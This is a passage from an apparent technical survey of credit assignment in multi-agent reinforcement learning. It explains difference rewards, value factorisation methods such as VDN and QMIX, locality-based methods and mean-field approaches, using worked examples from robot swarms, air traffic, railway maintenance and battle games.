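Here P is the time the robot worked undisturbed, C is the time it spent avoiding the collision, β is the gain from a second of work, and α is the loss from a second of avoidance. C̄ is the time each of the other robots loses. For every second that another robot spends on avoidance, the swarm loses α plus the β that robot would have gained by working.

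For example, in a swarm of four robots with α and β both 1, a robot that pushes through a crowd spends 2 seconds on avoidance, then works for 10 seconds, and makes each of the others lose 1 second. A robot that gives way spends 4 seconds on avoidance before the same 10 seconds of work, but makes each of the others lose only 0.2 seconds. The selfish reward, P − C, is 8 for pushing and 6 for giving way. The difference reward is 2 for pushing and 4.8 for giving way, which makes giving way the better choice for the robot.

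A robot can measure P and C but has to approximate C̄. Kaminka and Douchan derived upper and lower bounds on their reward from different assumptions about what would have happened without the robot. In their experiments with real and simulated robots, swarms generally did best when the robots specialised and learned different responses to collisions.

Shtossel and Kaminka tested swarms of 4 to 36 simulated robots in three arenas, after 12 simulated hours of training. They designed a compact learner that handles each of a robot's eight sensors separately, because real robots of this kind often have less than 200 kilobytes of memory. They compared it with a larger learner that stored all 256 combinations of sensor readings. For reasons they cannot yet explain, the larger learner did much worse when they replaced the difference reward with the selfish one, while the compact learner did about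 as well as before.

The benefit of learning was also uneven. In the arena with a central base, all methods collected about the same number of items with up to 12 robots, even one that avoided collisions by moving in random directions. The larger learner collected more than the other methods only with 28 or more robots, when collisions were common. With two bases, the compact learner collected fewer items than a standard avoidance rule that involves no learning. Robots can estimate a useful difference reward from little more than their own clocks, but in these tests a good fixed rule often worked just as well.

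### What the designer still chooses

With difference rewards, a designer doesn't have to list which events earn each agent a reward and how much. *Counterfactual rewards promote collective transport using individually controlled swarm microrobots* (2024) compared three kinds of reward for training a swarm of microrobots to move an object together. Difference rewards led to faster training and better final performance than team rewards. They also outperformed one set of hand-designed individual rewards, which had pushed the robots towards a biased strategy. To give the swarm a different task, the designer only has to define a different measure of group performance.

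The designer still has to know or learn what each agent affects, and has to choose the default action unless the method averages over the agent's own actions, as COMA does. The choice of what counts as an agent also determines how many must be trained. Tumer and Agogino had 20 to 50 fixes to train, while Curran and colleagues had 35,844 aircraft.

Most of the remaining hand design goes into G. For the air-traffic score, designers had to choose how to weigh delay against congestion and how steeply the congestion penalty rises. A mistake in any of these choices affects every agent, because difference rewards are aligned with the score as written. When Tumer and Agogino set α to 1, so that delays no longer counted, the agents eliminated congestion under every method tried by setting the spacing so wide that they blocked all air traffic.

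## Learning to divide a group reward among agents

A difference reward requires a score for something that didn't happen, such as the group's result without agent A. *Value factorisation* doesn't need that score. It uses only the shared reward to learn a separate value for each agent, so that the combined values predict the reward the whole group will get. Each agent then maximises its own value.

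### One value per agent

Each agent *i* has a network that outputs a value Qᵢ for each of its possible actions, given what it observes. A formula combines the values of the chosen actions into Q_tot, a prediction of the group's return. One step of training goes as follows:

1. The agents act, and the environment returns the shared reward r.
2. The algorithm takes the highest Q_tot available in the next state, multiplies it by the discount factor γ and adds r. The result is the target.
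3. It adjusts every agent's network slightly to bring Q_tot closer to the target.

After training, the designer discards the formula, and each agent picks the action with the highest Qᵢ. This works only if those separate choices form the joint action with the highest Q_tot, a requirement researchers call *individual-global-max*.

In 2017, Sunehag and colleagues met this requirement in the simplest way, with value-decomposition networks (VDN). As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, VDN adds up the values:

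Q_tot = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

A sum is highest when each of its terms is highest, so each agent can choose its action alone. This also makes the second step of training computationally feasible. With 100 agents and six actions each, the algorithm compares 600 values instead of every joint action.

Suppose agents B and C always walk through an open door. The group then collects three more items when A holds the door than when A picks up its own item, so VDN learns a value for holding the door that is 3 higher than its value for picking up the item. Only the differences between the values of one agent's actions matter, because adding 1 to all of A's values and subtracting 1 from all of B's leaves every sum the same. The values therefore don't measure what each agent contributed.

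VDN resembles the least-squares method that Bagnell and Ng tried on their game with one right answer per agent, since both fit a single total as a sum of unknown terms. The other agents' values can account for part of the variation in the total, which removes some of the noise for agent A, but not the noise that comes from luck. Bagnell and Ng's minimum on the number of trials also applies to VDN, because it learns from the shared reward alone.

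A sum can't represent a task in which the group earns 1 only if two agents both succeed, because one agent's success is then worth 1 or 0 depending on the other. QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the sum with a *mixing network*. A further network generates the mixing network's weights from the full state of the environment, and never makes them negative, so that

∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent *i*

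Raising one agent's value can therefore never lower Q_tot, and each agent can still choose its action alone. The mixing network can represent the task with two successes, and it can give an agent's value more weight in some states than in others. The agents don't need the full state when they act, because only the mixing network uses it.

### A game that defeats both formulas

Both methods can fail even with two agents and a single step. In this game, each agent picks one of three actions, and the table gives the group's reward:

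| | Agent 2: first action | Agent 2: second | Agent 2: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: first action | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1: second | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1: third | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The two agents get the highest reward, 8, when both pick their first action. But if they try all nine pairs of actions equally often, the first action earns −5.3 on average and each of the others earns −4. When the group reward is modeled as a sum of one value per agent, the best fit predicts −6.2 for the best pair and −3.6 for any pair in which neither agent picks its first action. The agents therefore choose one of those pairs and get 0.

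QMIX has more freedom, but it must rank agent 1's actions in the same order whatever agent 2 does. No fixed ranking is right here, because the first action is agent 1's best choice if agent 2 also picks its first action and its worst choice otherwise. If both agents rank the first action last, the best fit predicts −8 for every pair that contains it and 0 for the rest, with a total squared error of 320. Ranking it first, and predicting 8 for the best pair and −6 for every other pair, fits slightly better, with an error of 288. But training moves in small steps, and the first action's low average reward pushes the agents towards ranking it last.

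Once the agents have settled on a reward of 0, they rarely see evidence that they could do better. If each picks an action at random one time in ten, they try the first action together about once in 900 steps. One agent tries it alone 58 times as often, and the group loses 12 each time.

Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found this kind of failure in the Climb Game, a similar game with heavy penalties for mismatched choices, where neither VDN nor QMIX learned the correct joint values. Both methods performed optimally in a maintenance task with four components when the system needed at least three of them to work. Bhustali and colleagues suggest that factorisation suits such systems because nearly every component has to function, so repairing one is useful almost regardless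 of what happens to the others. With more spare components, the agents also have to agree on which ones to neglect. In that case, a planning algorithm and two other learning methods kept two components in repair and let the other two deteriorate towards failure.

One remedy is Weighted QMIX, which gives more weight to promising joint actions when it fits the values, according to *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025). In the game above, if each mismatched pair that contains a first action counts a tenth as much as the best pair, the five pairs with a first action have a weighted average of 2.3 instead of −8. That is more than the 0 the agents get by avoiding the first action. However, the algorithm has to find out which joint actions are promising. *Beyond Monotonicity* proposes dropping QMIX's restriction instead, and argues that ordinary exploration can steer an unrestricted network towards solutions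 in which each agent can still choose its action on its own.

A method that can represent more games doesn't always find better solutions. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which QMIX easily finds the best solution, while training with QPLEX, a later method that can represent more games than QMIX, can get stuck in either of two inferior ones.

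### From two agents to 25

Several recent studies report that factorisation performs worse as groups grow, but their groups are small. In *MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025), QMIX's return fell from 3.25 with two robots to 1.45 with six, although the larger group trained for twice as many steps. The larger group also had a larger warehouse, so the extra robots may not be the main cause. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) compared more methods and found that QMIX and QPLEX settled on worse policies as the number of agents rose, and fell well behind actor-critic methods. QPLEX already performed poorly when eight agents had to spread out over landmarks.

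*QLLM* (2025) used a similar landmark task with 15 and 25 agents, and found that factorisation methods' performance dropped significantly. These results come from the developers of a rival method, in which a language model writes the formula that combines the agents' values. In *PairVDN* (2025), 16 agents had to build a tower. In 400-step episodes, VDN did about as well as a version that also assigns values to pairs of agents. In 1,000-step episodes, VDN's agents slowly dispersed while the pairwise agents stayed together, and the pairwise version scored clearly higher.

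The number of agents may matter less than the task. Le and Ta found that QMIX did consistently well in all six of their StarCraft-style battles, including one with 25 marines, but failed to learn level-based foraging on a 15-by-15 grid with only four agents and rare rewards. Independent Q-learning with individual rewards did better on that foraging task.

None of these tests had more than 25 agents, so they are weak evidence about groups of a hundred or more. Each added agent gives QMIX's mixing network another input and the shared reward another source of variation. Mean-field methods avoid the growing number of inputs by replacing the other agents with an average. Another approach ignores agents that can't have affected a result.

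### Cutting off distant agents

In many networks, an agent directly affects only its neighbours. Qu and colleagues give the example of phones and other devices that send data packets through shared access points. Two users are neighbours if they can reach the same access point. A user earns a reward of 1 for a delivered packet, but if two users send to the same point at once, neither packet gets through. A user that maximised only its own deliveries would gain nothing by waiting so that a neighbour's packet could get through. The group objective is the average of all users' rewards, so an update for one user should also count its neighbours' deliveries.

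Scalable Actor-Critic estimates each agent's return using only the states and actions of agents within κ links. If each agent affects only its direct neighbours in one step, agents more than κ links away cannot affect a given agent's reward until step κ + 1. By then the discount factor has reduced that reward to γ^(κ+1) of its original weight. The estimate's error is of the order ρ^(κ+1), where ρ is at most γ.

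Exponential shrinkage can still be slow. At γ = 0.9, agents more than ten links away could in the worst case change an agent's return by 31% of its maximum, and this share falls to about 1% at 40 links. In practice, influence usually weakens at each link, which makes ρ smaller than γ. If it doesn't, the neighbourhood quickly becomes too large to manage. On a street grid, a neighbourhood that reaches two links from a crossing contains 13 crossings, including the one at its centre. If each has two states and two actions, there are about 67 million combinations.

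*Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Ying, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extends the cut-off to objectives that are not sums of rewards over time, such as how evenly an agent visits different states. It replaces the reward with a "shadow reward", the rate at which the objective rises when the agent spends more time in a given situation. When the objective is even visits, the shadow reward is highest in the states the agent has visited least. If influence falls exponentially with distance, as the strength of a radio signal can, the error in the gradient still shrinks exponentially as κ grows. However, the group's objective must be an average of the agents' separate objectives, which rules out many team scores.

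### Learning the individual rewards

Scalable Actor-Critic needs every agent's individual reward as data. If the environment returns only a total, an algorithm can try to learn the individual rewards first. LOMAQ, from *Locality Matters* (Zohar, Mannor and Tennenholtz, 2021), does this. It gives each agent a reward network that takes in only the agent's own state and action, and trains these networks together until their outputs add up to the observed total.

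LOMAQ then combines this with a version of QMIX. It learns a separate return for each agent or small group of agents instead of a single Q_tot, and each return can depend on the values of neighbouring agents. An agent's value therefore reflects its effect on its neighbours' returns as well as its own. As in QMIX, raising an agent's value can never lower any of these returns, so the total is highest when each agent picks its highest-valued action.

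For a simplified one-step problem with n agents and K actions each, Zohar and colleagues proved a bound on the reward lost while learning with separate rewards. The bound grows with √(nK), compared with √(Kⁿ) for a standard algorithm that treats every joint action as its own option.

LOMAQ was tested with 15 agents in two tasks. In one, each agent balanced a pole on a cart, and springs connected neighbouring carts. In the other, agents confined to overlapping regions had to cover landmarks. LOMAQ learned faster than the other methods and ended with better results, and the version that had to learn the individual rewards from the total was only slightly slower. Independent agents trained on their own rewards also learned quickly, but settled on worse policies.

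The learned rewards can be wrong when agents' contributions overlap. Suppose a landmark is worth 1 when one or both of two agents stand on it, and 0 when neither does. Two separate rewards that fit the cases with no agent or one agent there must add up to 2 when both are there, as Zohar and colleagues observed. The second agent would then earn as much by joining the first as by covering another landmark.

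Adding reward terms that depend on pairs of agents solves this. A term of −1 for sharing the landmark, split equally between the two agents, brings the total back to 1. Without a penalty on these terms, the algorithm can put the whole reward into them and leave the individual rewards at zero. The method also requires that the pairs of agents that can affect each other be specified in advance and stay the same during training.

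### Counting rewards only after an action can reach them

Le and Ta start from individual rewards and a similar idea of influence, but let the links change from step to step. Their *dependence graph* has an arrow from agent *j* to agent *i* whenever *j*'s current state and action can affect *i*'s next state. Following the arrows through time gives the *first meeting time* Tⱼᵢ, the number of steps before *j*'s action can reach *i*, directly or through other agents. It is 0 for an agent's effect on itself and infinite if no path exists.

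The group objective is the sum of all the agents' returns. To improve agent *j*'s policy, an ordinary policy gradient method multiplies each update by all the rewards that everyone receives afterwards. Le and Ta count agent *i*'s rewards only from the first meeting time onwards:

∇ⱼJ ∝ Σᵢ E[ ∇log πⱼ(aⱼ | sⱼ) × Σ_{k ≥ Tⱼᵢ} γᵏ rᵢ(k) ]

Here πⱼ is *j*'s policy, aⱼ and sⱼ are its action and state, and rᵢ(k) is *i*'s reward k steps later. The omitted rewards cannot depend on the action, so leaving them out makes the gradient less noisy without changing its expected value. Scalable Actor-Critic, by contrast, introduces a small error by ignoring distant agents.

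In the door example, no path leads from A to the 200 agents out of its sight, so A's updates never include their rewards. A's updates do include B's and C's rewards as soon as the open door can affect where they go. A therefore learns from the four items B and C collect, without noise from the other agents' rewards and without calculating what would have happened in its absence.

Le and Ta also proved how this changes an upper bound on the number of samples that training needs. For N agents, the bounds are

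- standard policy gradient: N × N² × M
- with the dependence graph: N × Γ × M

where M contains the same terms in both cases, such as the required accuracy. To calculate Γ, take the highest average value that γ^(Tⱼᵢ) can have under any policy, for each ordered pair of agents, and add these up. At γ = 0.9, a pair that always meets after ten steps adds 0.35, and a pair that never meets adds nothing. If no agent affects another, Γ equals N. If everyone affects everyone at once, it is close to N² and the graph brings almost no benefit.

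For a thousand agents in a ring, each directly affecting only its two neighbours, Γ is about 19,000 at γ = 0.9, compared with an N² of a million, so the bound falls by a factor of about 53. At γ = 0.99, the factor is only about 5, because rewards far in the future count for more and influence has time to travel further round the ring.

The theorem guarantees that the gradient becomes small. Under a further condition, it also guarantees that no agent could do much better for the group by changing its policy alone. Two hunters who both chase hares meet that standard, even though they would do better by switching together to hunting a stag.

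### Known and learned graphs

Le and Ta first tested the method with a graph they already knew, in the landmark task where one hub agent loses reward for every uncovered landmark. The other agents affect the hub but not each other, so each of them learns from two rewards, its own and the hub's, however many agents there are. The method did well at every group size, and its advantage over training on the shared reward increased with group size.

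The graph is usually unknown, so Le and Ta also developed a way to learn it from experience. Suppose B's next position reveals whether the door was open. Someone who knows B's movements can then work out what A did, so A's action affected B. Le and Ta therefore train two networks to predict A's action. One receives only A's state, while the other also receives B's state before and after the action. If the second network's remaining uncertainty is less than 90% of the first's, the algorithm draws an arrow from A to B. Since it may miss some arrows, it still gives 5% weight to the reward signals of agents that appear to be out of reach.

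In level-based foraging with two to four agents, the learned graph did better than either individual or shared rewards. When each agent had a separate critic, the learned graph's interquartile mean was 0.89, compared with 0.68 for the better of the other two. With a centralised critic, it was 0.85, compared with 0.77. The learned graph did almost as well as one that Le and Ta drew by hand, which linked each agent to at most two others within two squares.

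It brought no such improvement in the StarCraft-style battles, which had up to 25 agents. In most of them, including the one with 25 marines, it did about as well as the shared reward with a centralised critic. In the corridor scenario it beat the shared reward, but so did individual rewards.

Le and Ta identify two weaknesses that may explain this. The method assumes that an agent's own state shows who can affect it next, but in a battle an opponent or teammate can arrive from outside its view. The learned graph also includes only the effects of other agents' actions, whereas their positions or health may matter more. Larger groups would add a practical problem because the algorithm checks every ordered pair of agents at every step, which means 600 pairs for 25 agents and 999,000 for 1,000 agents.

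### Splitting the cost of a railway

Some designers divide the group's reward by hand instead of learning the division. *Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Arcieri, Duthé and colleagues, 2026) does this for railway maintenance around Zurich. Each 150-metre section of track is an agent. Every six months, over a simulated 25 years, each agent chooses whether to leave its section alone, repack the stones under the track or renew it.

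The group objective is to minimise total cost, which is the cost of the work plus a large penalty for unsafe track. Work is cheaper when it is done on connected sections at the same time. In the study's example figures, renewing one section alone costs 615 units, while renewing two neighbouring sections together costs 490.4 units each.

To make credit assignment easier than with a single total, Arcieri and colleagues rewarded each agent for keeping its own section's costs down, and trained a critic to predict each section's future costs separately. The total was already a sum of section costs, so they didn't need to invent the individual amounts.

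This split is exact in that the sections' costs add up to the total, but it would give agents the right incentives only if no agent's action changed another section's costs. Suppose one section needs renewal now and its neighbour could be renewed at the same time or later. Renewing the neighbour now costs it 490.4 but saves the first section 124.6, so the net cost to the railway is 365.8. If early renewal would save the neighbour 400 in later costs, renewing both now would benefit the railway, but the neighbour's agent would keep its own section's costs lower by waiting.

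The agents nonetheless learned to group their work, since a section that joins its neighbours also lowers its own bill. All of them shared a policy that took in information about the surrounding network, using either a graph convolutional network or a graph transformer. Arcieri and colleagues trained them on only 52 sections, which took about an hour and a half, and then used the same policy on two larger networks without further training. The table gives the total cost in each:

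| Policy | 349 sections | 1,016 sections |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed repair thresholds, tuned by search | 72,521 | 214,553 |
| Agent trained on one isolated section | 72,380 | 214,900 |
| Graph convolutional network | 62,691 | 179,491 |
| Graph transformer | 61,671 | 175,028 |

The graph transformer cut costs by 15% on the medium network and 18% on the large one, compared with fixed thresholds. The agent trained in isolation did no better than the thresholds, which suggests that most of the gain came from coordination. On the 349 sections, a standard method needed about seven days of training to perform comparably to the transferred policies. The thousand agents in the last column never trained together, so the method avoids the problem of learning in a large group. Arcieri and colleagues also don't report a run in which agents learned from the undivided total, so their results don't measure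 the benefit of dividing it.

Le and Ta's method could correct the incentive while keeping the costs separate, because it allows a second graph for effects on other agents' rewards within the same step. If that graph had arrows between sections that can share work, the neighbour's update would include the 124.6 it saves the first section by joining, so joining would count as the 365.8 it actually costs the railway.

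## Describing a population to its members: observations and mean-field methods

Designers of large groups choose by hand both what each agent observes about the others and what reward it receives. Listing every other agent's position and speed, the obvious choice, stops working as the group grows.

Hüttenrauch, Šošić and Neumann (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Systems*, explain why a list of observations about the other agents is a poor input for a neural network. The network takes a fixed number of inputs, but the list grows with the group and shrinks when agents die or move out of range. An agent that observes five numbers about each of the others needs 95 inputs in a group of 20 and 4,995 in a group of 1,000. The list also has no natural order. Nineteen neighbours can be listed in about 10¹⁷ orders, and the network has to learn that they all describe the same situation.

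### Descriptions of a fixed size

The square of cells that each soldier sees in MAgent avoids these problems. The input is the same size whether the square contains two soldiers or fifty, and their positions in the grid determine their order in the input. But each additional property, such as speed or heading, requires another full layer of cells, and the soldier sees nothing outside the square. A density map, such as MAgent2's optional minimap, covers the whole world in coarser cells but shows only how crowded each cell is.

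Designers can also list only the nearest few agents, in order of distance. This keeps their exact positions, but the list changes abruptly when two neighbours swap places in the order. A policy given only the nearest five agents also cannot respond to the sixth.

Hüttenrauch, Šošić and Neumann (2017) had earlier used a histogram in *Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Systems*. Their simulated agents resemble Kilobots, small robots that can measure a neighbour's distance but not its direction. Each agent received 21 numbers describing the distribution of distances to its neighbours. In one task, the whole group earned a reward for every pair of agents between 1.5 and 3 units apart, minus a small penalty for movement. The reward was simple, but the designers had to choose the histogram's range, the number of entries and how far they overlapped.

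### Averaging learned features

In their 2018 paper, Hüttenrauch and colleagues let training find the description instead. Agent *i* summarises the agents it can observe as

μᵢ = (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ φ(oᵢⱼ)

where nᵢ is the number of agents it observes, oᵢⱼ is what it observes about agent *j*, and φ is a small neural network with 64 outputs. The algorithm passes each neighbour's description through this same network, averages the results, and feeds the 64 averages to the policy along with the agent's information about itself. Training adjusts φ and the policy together. This *mean embedding* has the same size for any number of neighbours, and their order makes no difference to an average.

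Averaging the raw observations would lose information about where the neighbours are. One neighbour ten metres to the left and another ten metres to the right have an average position of zero, the same as two neighbours at the agent's own position. If one output of φ is 1 for neighbours on the left and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 for neighbours on the right and 0 otherwise, both outputs average 0.5, and the policy can use these averages to detect that the agent is between its neighbours.

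A histogram is a mean embedding with a hand-made φ, which outputs 1 for the bin that contains the neighbour and 0 for all the others. Hüttenrauch and colleagues used eight bins for distance and eight for direction, which makes 64 combinations. Describing each neighbour by five numbers instead of two, with eight bins each, would take 32,768 combinations, while a learned φ would need only three more inputs.

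They compared these descriptions on three kinds of task. All the agents shared one policy, and the reward depended on the whole group:

| Task | Agents in training | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting at one point | 20 | Minus the average distance between pairs, with a small penalty for large actions |
| Catching one evader | 10, or 20 with a limited view | Minus the evader's distance from the nearest pursuer |
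| Catching five evaders | 50 | Number of evaders caught in that step |

The evaders followed a fixed rule. In the task with one evader, the evader could move twice as fast as the pursuers and the world had no corners to trap it in, so the pursuers had to surround it.

In the meeting task, every description led to a successful policy, though the plain histogram did worst. The learned embedding did about as well as a smoothed histogram when it received only distance and direction. It did better when it also received the neighbours' headings and relative speeds, and the agents ended up about half as far apart. Neither kind of histogram could solve the task with this extra information. The learned embedding's advantage therefore came mostly from the additional measurements it could use. In the task with 50 pursuers, the learned embedding did much better than the smoothed histogram, and agents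 that received a plain list failed to learn.

The learning curves show the median of the best five runs, so they don't show how often training failed. In the task with one evader, the pursuers learned to catch it in only 10 of 16 runs with the mean embedding. In the other six, they circled it.

Because the input has a fixed size, Hüttenrauch and colleagues could run the trained policies in groups of other sizes. A policy trained to make 20 agents meet also worked with 100. Pursuers trained in a group of 10 caught the evader faster in a group of 50, but struggled in a group of five because their circle had gaps.

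The average does not show how many neighbours an agent has. For the meeting task in which agents had a limited view, Hüttenrauch and colleagues added that number to each agent's observations. They also let each agent tell its neighbours how many others it could see, which gives some indication of the direction of the swarm's centre. In the pursuit task, messages between neighbours gave each agent the length of the shortest chain of agents leading to the evader. Both additions improved the results. These swarms learned from simple shared rewards, but the researchers built knowledge of each task into what the agents observed.

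### Responding to the average action

A *mean-field method* replaces the other agents by their average or distribution, an idea that comes from physics. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to actions. Instead of learning a value for every joint action, Yang and colleagues approximate agent *i*'s value as

Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N) ≈ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, āᵢ)

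where āᵢ is the average action of its neighbours. If seven of ten neighbours attack and three retreat, āᵢ is 0.7 for attacking and 0.3 for retreating. With six possible actions, it is always six numbers, however many neighbours there are.

To justify this, Yang and colleagues assume that an agent's value is an average over its pairings with each neighbour. They write each neighbour's action as the average action plus a deviation. The deviations add up to zero, so their direct effects cancel, and the remaining error is small if the value changes smoothly with a neighbour's action. The assumption about pairs rules out some kinds of teamwork. For example, if lifting an object takes three robots, one neighbour's help is useful only if another neighbour helps too.

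Each agent's best action depends on the average action, which depends on what all the agents choose. Yang and colleagues avoid this circularity by using the average from the previous step. *Decentralized Mean Field Games* (2021) attributes a loss in performance to this delay and trains a network to predict the current average instead. In the battle game, the network's predictions became steadily more accurate during training.

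Yang and colleagues tested a Q-learning version, MF-Q, and an actor-critic version, MF-AC. One of their tests had a group objective. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 9, and the group's score depends only on the total x:

G(x) = x · exp(−(x − 400)² / 200²)

The score is highest at a total of about 445. With 100 agents, all the methods did well. With 500 and 1,000, the two mean-field versions learned good choices, while four other methods failed to learn at all. The 100-agent test was very easy because 100 agents choosing at random average a total of 450, almost exactly the best one. A thousand agents choosing at random total around 4,500, where the score is practically zero, so the larger groups had a much harder starting point as well as more noise.

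The best-known results come from MAgent's battle game, with 64 soldiers on each side. Each soldier earned the game's default individual rewards. Yang and colleagues trained each method through 2,000 rounds of self-play and then had the trained armies fight each other. MF-Q clearly beat independent Q-learning, which is the same algorithm without the average action. But independent Q-learning did far better than MF-AC, so the choice of learning algorithm could matter more than the average action. The methods ranked in the same order with 8, 144 and 256 soldiers on each side.

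These battles are good evidence that soldiers who pursue their own rewards fight better when they take their neighbours' actions into account, but they don't test whether a group objective can train an army. The convergence proof is also about self-interested agents, and shows that MF-Q's values converge to those of a Nash equilibrium under strong assumptions.

### Mean-field games and mean-field control

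According to the survey *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the average in Yang's method leaves out the distribution of the agents' states. Two older mathematical theories use this distribution. In a *mean-field game*, each agent pursues its own interest, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium. In *mean-field control*, all the agents follow one policy, which the designer chooses to maximise the population's average return. *Convergence of Actor-Critic Learning for Mean Field Games and Mean Field Control* (2025) describes this solution as the social optimum.

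Let J(π, μ) be the return of one agent that uses policy π while the rest of the population has distribution μ. Let μ(π) be the distribution that results when everyone uses π. The two objectives are then

- game: find a policy π* such that J(π*, μ(π*)) ≥ J(π, μ(π*)) for every other policy π
- control: find the policy π that maximises J(π, μ(π))

In a mean-field game, the population is held fixed while one agent considers changing its policy, because a single agent is too small to affect the population. In mean-field control, all agents change policy together, so the population changes too.

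Suppose many drivers choose between two roads. The motorway always takes 60 minutes. The short road takes 60x minutes, where x is the share of drivers who use it.

| Share on the short road | Time on the short road | Time on the motorway | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15 minutes | 60 minutes | 48.75 minutes |
| 50% | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 75% | 45 minutes | 60 minutes | 48.75 minutes |
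| 100% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |

If each driver minimises its own time, it takes the short road, which is faster whenever anyone is still on the motorway. All the drivers end up on the short road and take 60 minutes. The best single policy is for each driver to choose a road by tossing a coin, which cuts the average to 45 minutes. A driver on the motorway could still save half an hour by switching, but would delay everyone already on the short road. A difference reward would include that delay, so self-interested drivers would also split evenly.

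### From an infinite population to N agents

Both theories start from an infinite population, in which chance averages out. When a finite group of N drivers choose by coin toss, the share on the short road varies around one half with a standard deviation of 1/(2√N), which is 5 percentage points for 100 drivers and 0.5 for 10,000.

The 1/√N error bound of Gu and colleagues limits how far a group's average return can differ from the infinite-population value. Halving the bound takes four times as many agents, but the actual error can be much smaller than the bound. In the road example, the average trip under the coin-tossing policy takes 45 + 15/N minutes, so with 100 drivers it is only 0.15 minutes longer than the theory predicts.

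Besides identical, interchangeable agents, the theorem requires rewards, transitions and policies that change smoothly with the shares of agents in each state and taking each action. The proof also requires

γ (2L_P + 1)(1 + L_Π) < 1

where L_P limits how strongly an agent's next state depends on the population, and L_Π limits how strongly its policy does. This is a severe restriction. At γ = 0.9, even if the policy ignores the population completely, L_P must be below about 0.056. Moving the entire population from one state to another, with the mix of actions unchanged, could then change the chance of any particular next state by at most 6 percentage points. A door that opens as soon as one agent holds it breaks the condition, because a tiny change in the shares changes what B and C can do. Mean-field algorithms may still work in such cases, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

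To learn the control policy, Gu and colleagues treat the entire population as one learner. Its state is the distribution of agents across individual states, and its action is a rule that gives the probability of each individual action in each of those states. In an infinite population, these two fully determine the next distribution, so the algorithm needs to try each combination only once. The amount of data still rises steeply with the number of individual states. With five states, three actions, and probabilities to the nearest tenth or so, there are on the order of 10¹⁰ possible rules. In a test on network traffic, the algorithm outperformed existing multi-agent methods with more than 50 agents.

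Recent work has extended the range of algorithms. *Convergence of Actor-Critic Learning for Mean Field Games and Mean Field Control* covers both games and control with continuous states and actions, and gives an algorithm for many large cooperative groups that compete with one another. *Model-free policy gradient for discrete-time mean-field control* (2026) introduces what it describes as the first policy gradient algorithm for control problems that proceed in steps, as most reinforcement learning environments do. These advances are mainly theoretical and are not comparable to training an army of hundreds in a game such as MAgent's.

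Carmona and Laurière (2026), in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, pay particular attention to randomness that affects every agent. In a large population of drivers, the effects of individual accidents average out, but those of a snowstorm that slows everyone do not. Such randomness makes the population's distribution unpredictable even in the limit of infinitely many agents. A policy that could otherwise rely on a forecast of the distribution may therefore have to observe it, which brings back the problem of how to describe the population to its members.

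### Sampling a few agents

Even a complete set of shares can be too large to learn from. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Global Decision Making* (Anand and Qu, 2024) studies a single decision-maker whose choices affect many local agents. In one example, an electricity regulator sets a consumption target for its users, who react to the target but do not learn. The overall reward is the regulator's own reward plus the average of the users' rewards.

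If there are 1,000 users, each in one of five states, a table of values for every possible set of shares has on the order of 10¹⁵ entries for each state and action of the regulator. Anand and Qu's algorithm avoids this in two stages:

1. During training, it picks k users at random and learns the best policy for a system that contains only them.
2. During use, it draws a new random sample of k users at every step and acts as if they were the whole population.

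With k = 10, the table shrinks to about 10⁵ entries. Anand and Qu prove that the policy's shortfall from the best possible return shrinks roughly as 1/√k, and that the upper bound on this shortfall barely depends on population size. For the same reason, an opinion poll's accuracy depends on how many people are polled and hardly at all on the size of the country.

The guarantee is weak for small samples. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, no policy can earn a return above 10, but with five user states and three regulator actions, the bound on the shortfall drops below 10 only when k reaches about 3,500. In simulations, the method worked with far smaller samples. Anand and Qu tested it with 8 and 50 electricity users and with a dispatcher that assigned jobs to 50 queues, and performance generally improved as the sample grew. Those groups are small, so only the theory supports sampling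 in a population of thousands so far.

*Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Karmarkar and Qu, 2024) lets the local agents act as well. Each samples k − 1 others before choosing an action, and all of them optimize the same average reward. The shortfall again shrinks roughly as 1/√k.

Both methods rely on being able to contact any agent in the sample. In *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, Anand and Karmarkar (2026) study a harder case in which the local agents can't communicate with each other. A local agent sees only its own state and the decision-maker's, while the decision-maker sees k local agents at a time. The algorithm alternates between improving the decision-maker's policy and improving the policy the local agents share. It ends near a point where changing either policy alone would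 bring little benefit, so the agents can miss a better outcome that requires changing both, like the two hunters who settle on hares.

### What an average leaves out

A distribution over the whole population doesn't show which agents are close to each other. Methods that ignore distant agents preserve this local structure, but they become impractical when an agent interacts directly with nearly everyone, as Anand and Qu's regulator does. Some researchers describe uneven connections with *graphons*, functions that give the strength of the link between any two members of an infinite population. Anand and Qu point out that graphons lose detail about how any particular finite network is connected.

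Rare individuals almost disappear in an average. In a group of 200, the one agent that holds the door accounts for half a percent of the average action, although B and C can collect nothing without it. If B and C instead sample ten agents at random, they miss it about 19 times out of 20. Taking the highest value of each feature, rather than the average, would preserve a single unusual neighbour. Hüttenrauch and colleagues tried this in the task with one evader, but the pursuers learned to catch it in only 4 of 16 runs, compared with 10 when they used the average.

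Averaging neighbours' actions also hides their roles. If half of a soldier's neighbours attack, the average action is the same whether the attackers are healthy or nearly dead. *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* keeps a separate average for each type of agent. The agents know the types in advance in two of its three games and have to work them out during play in the third.

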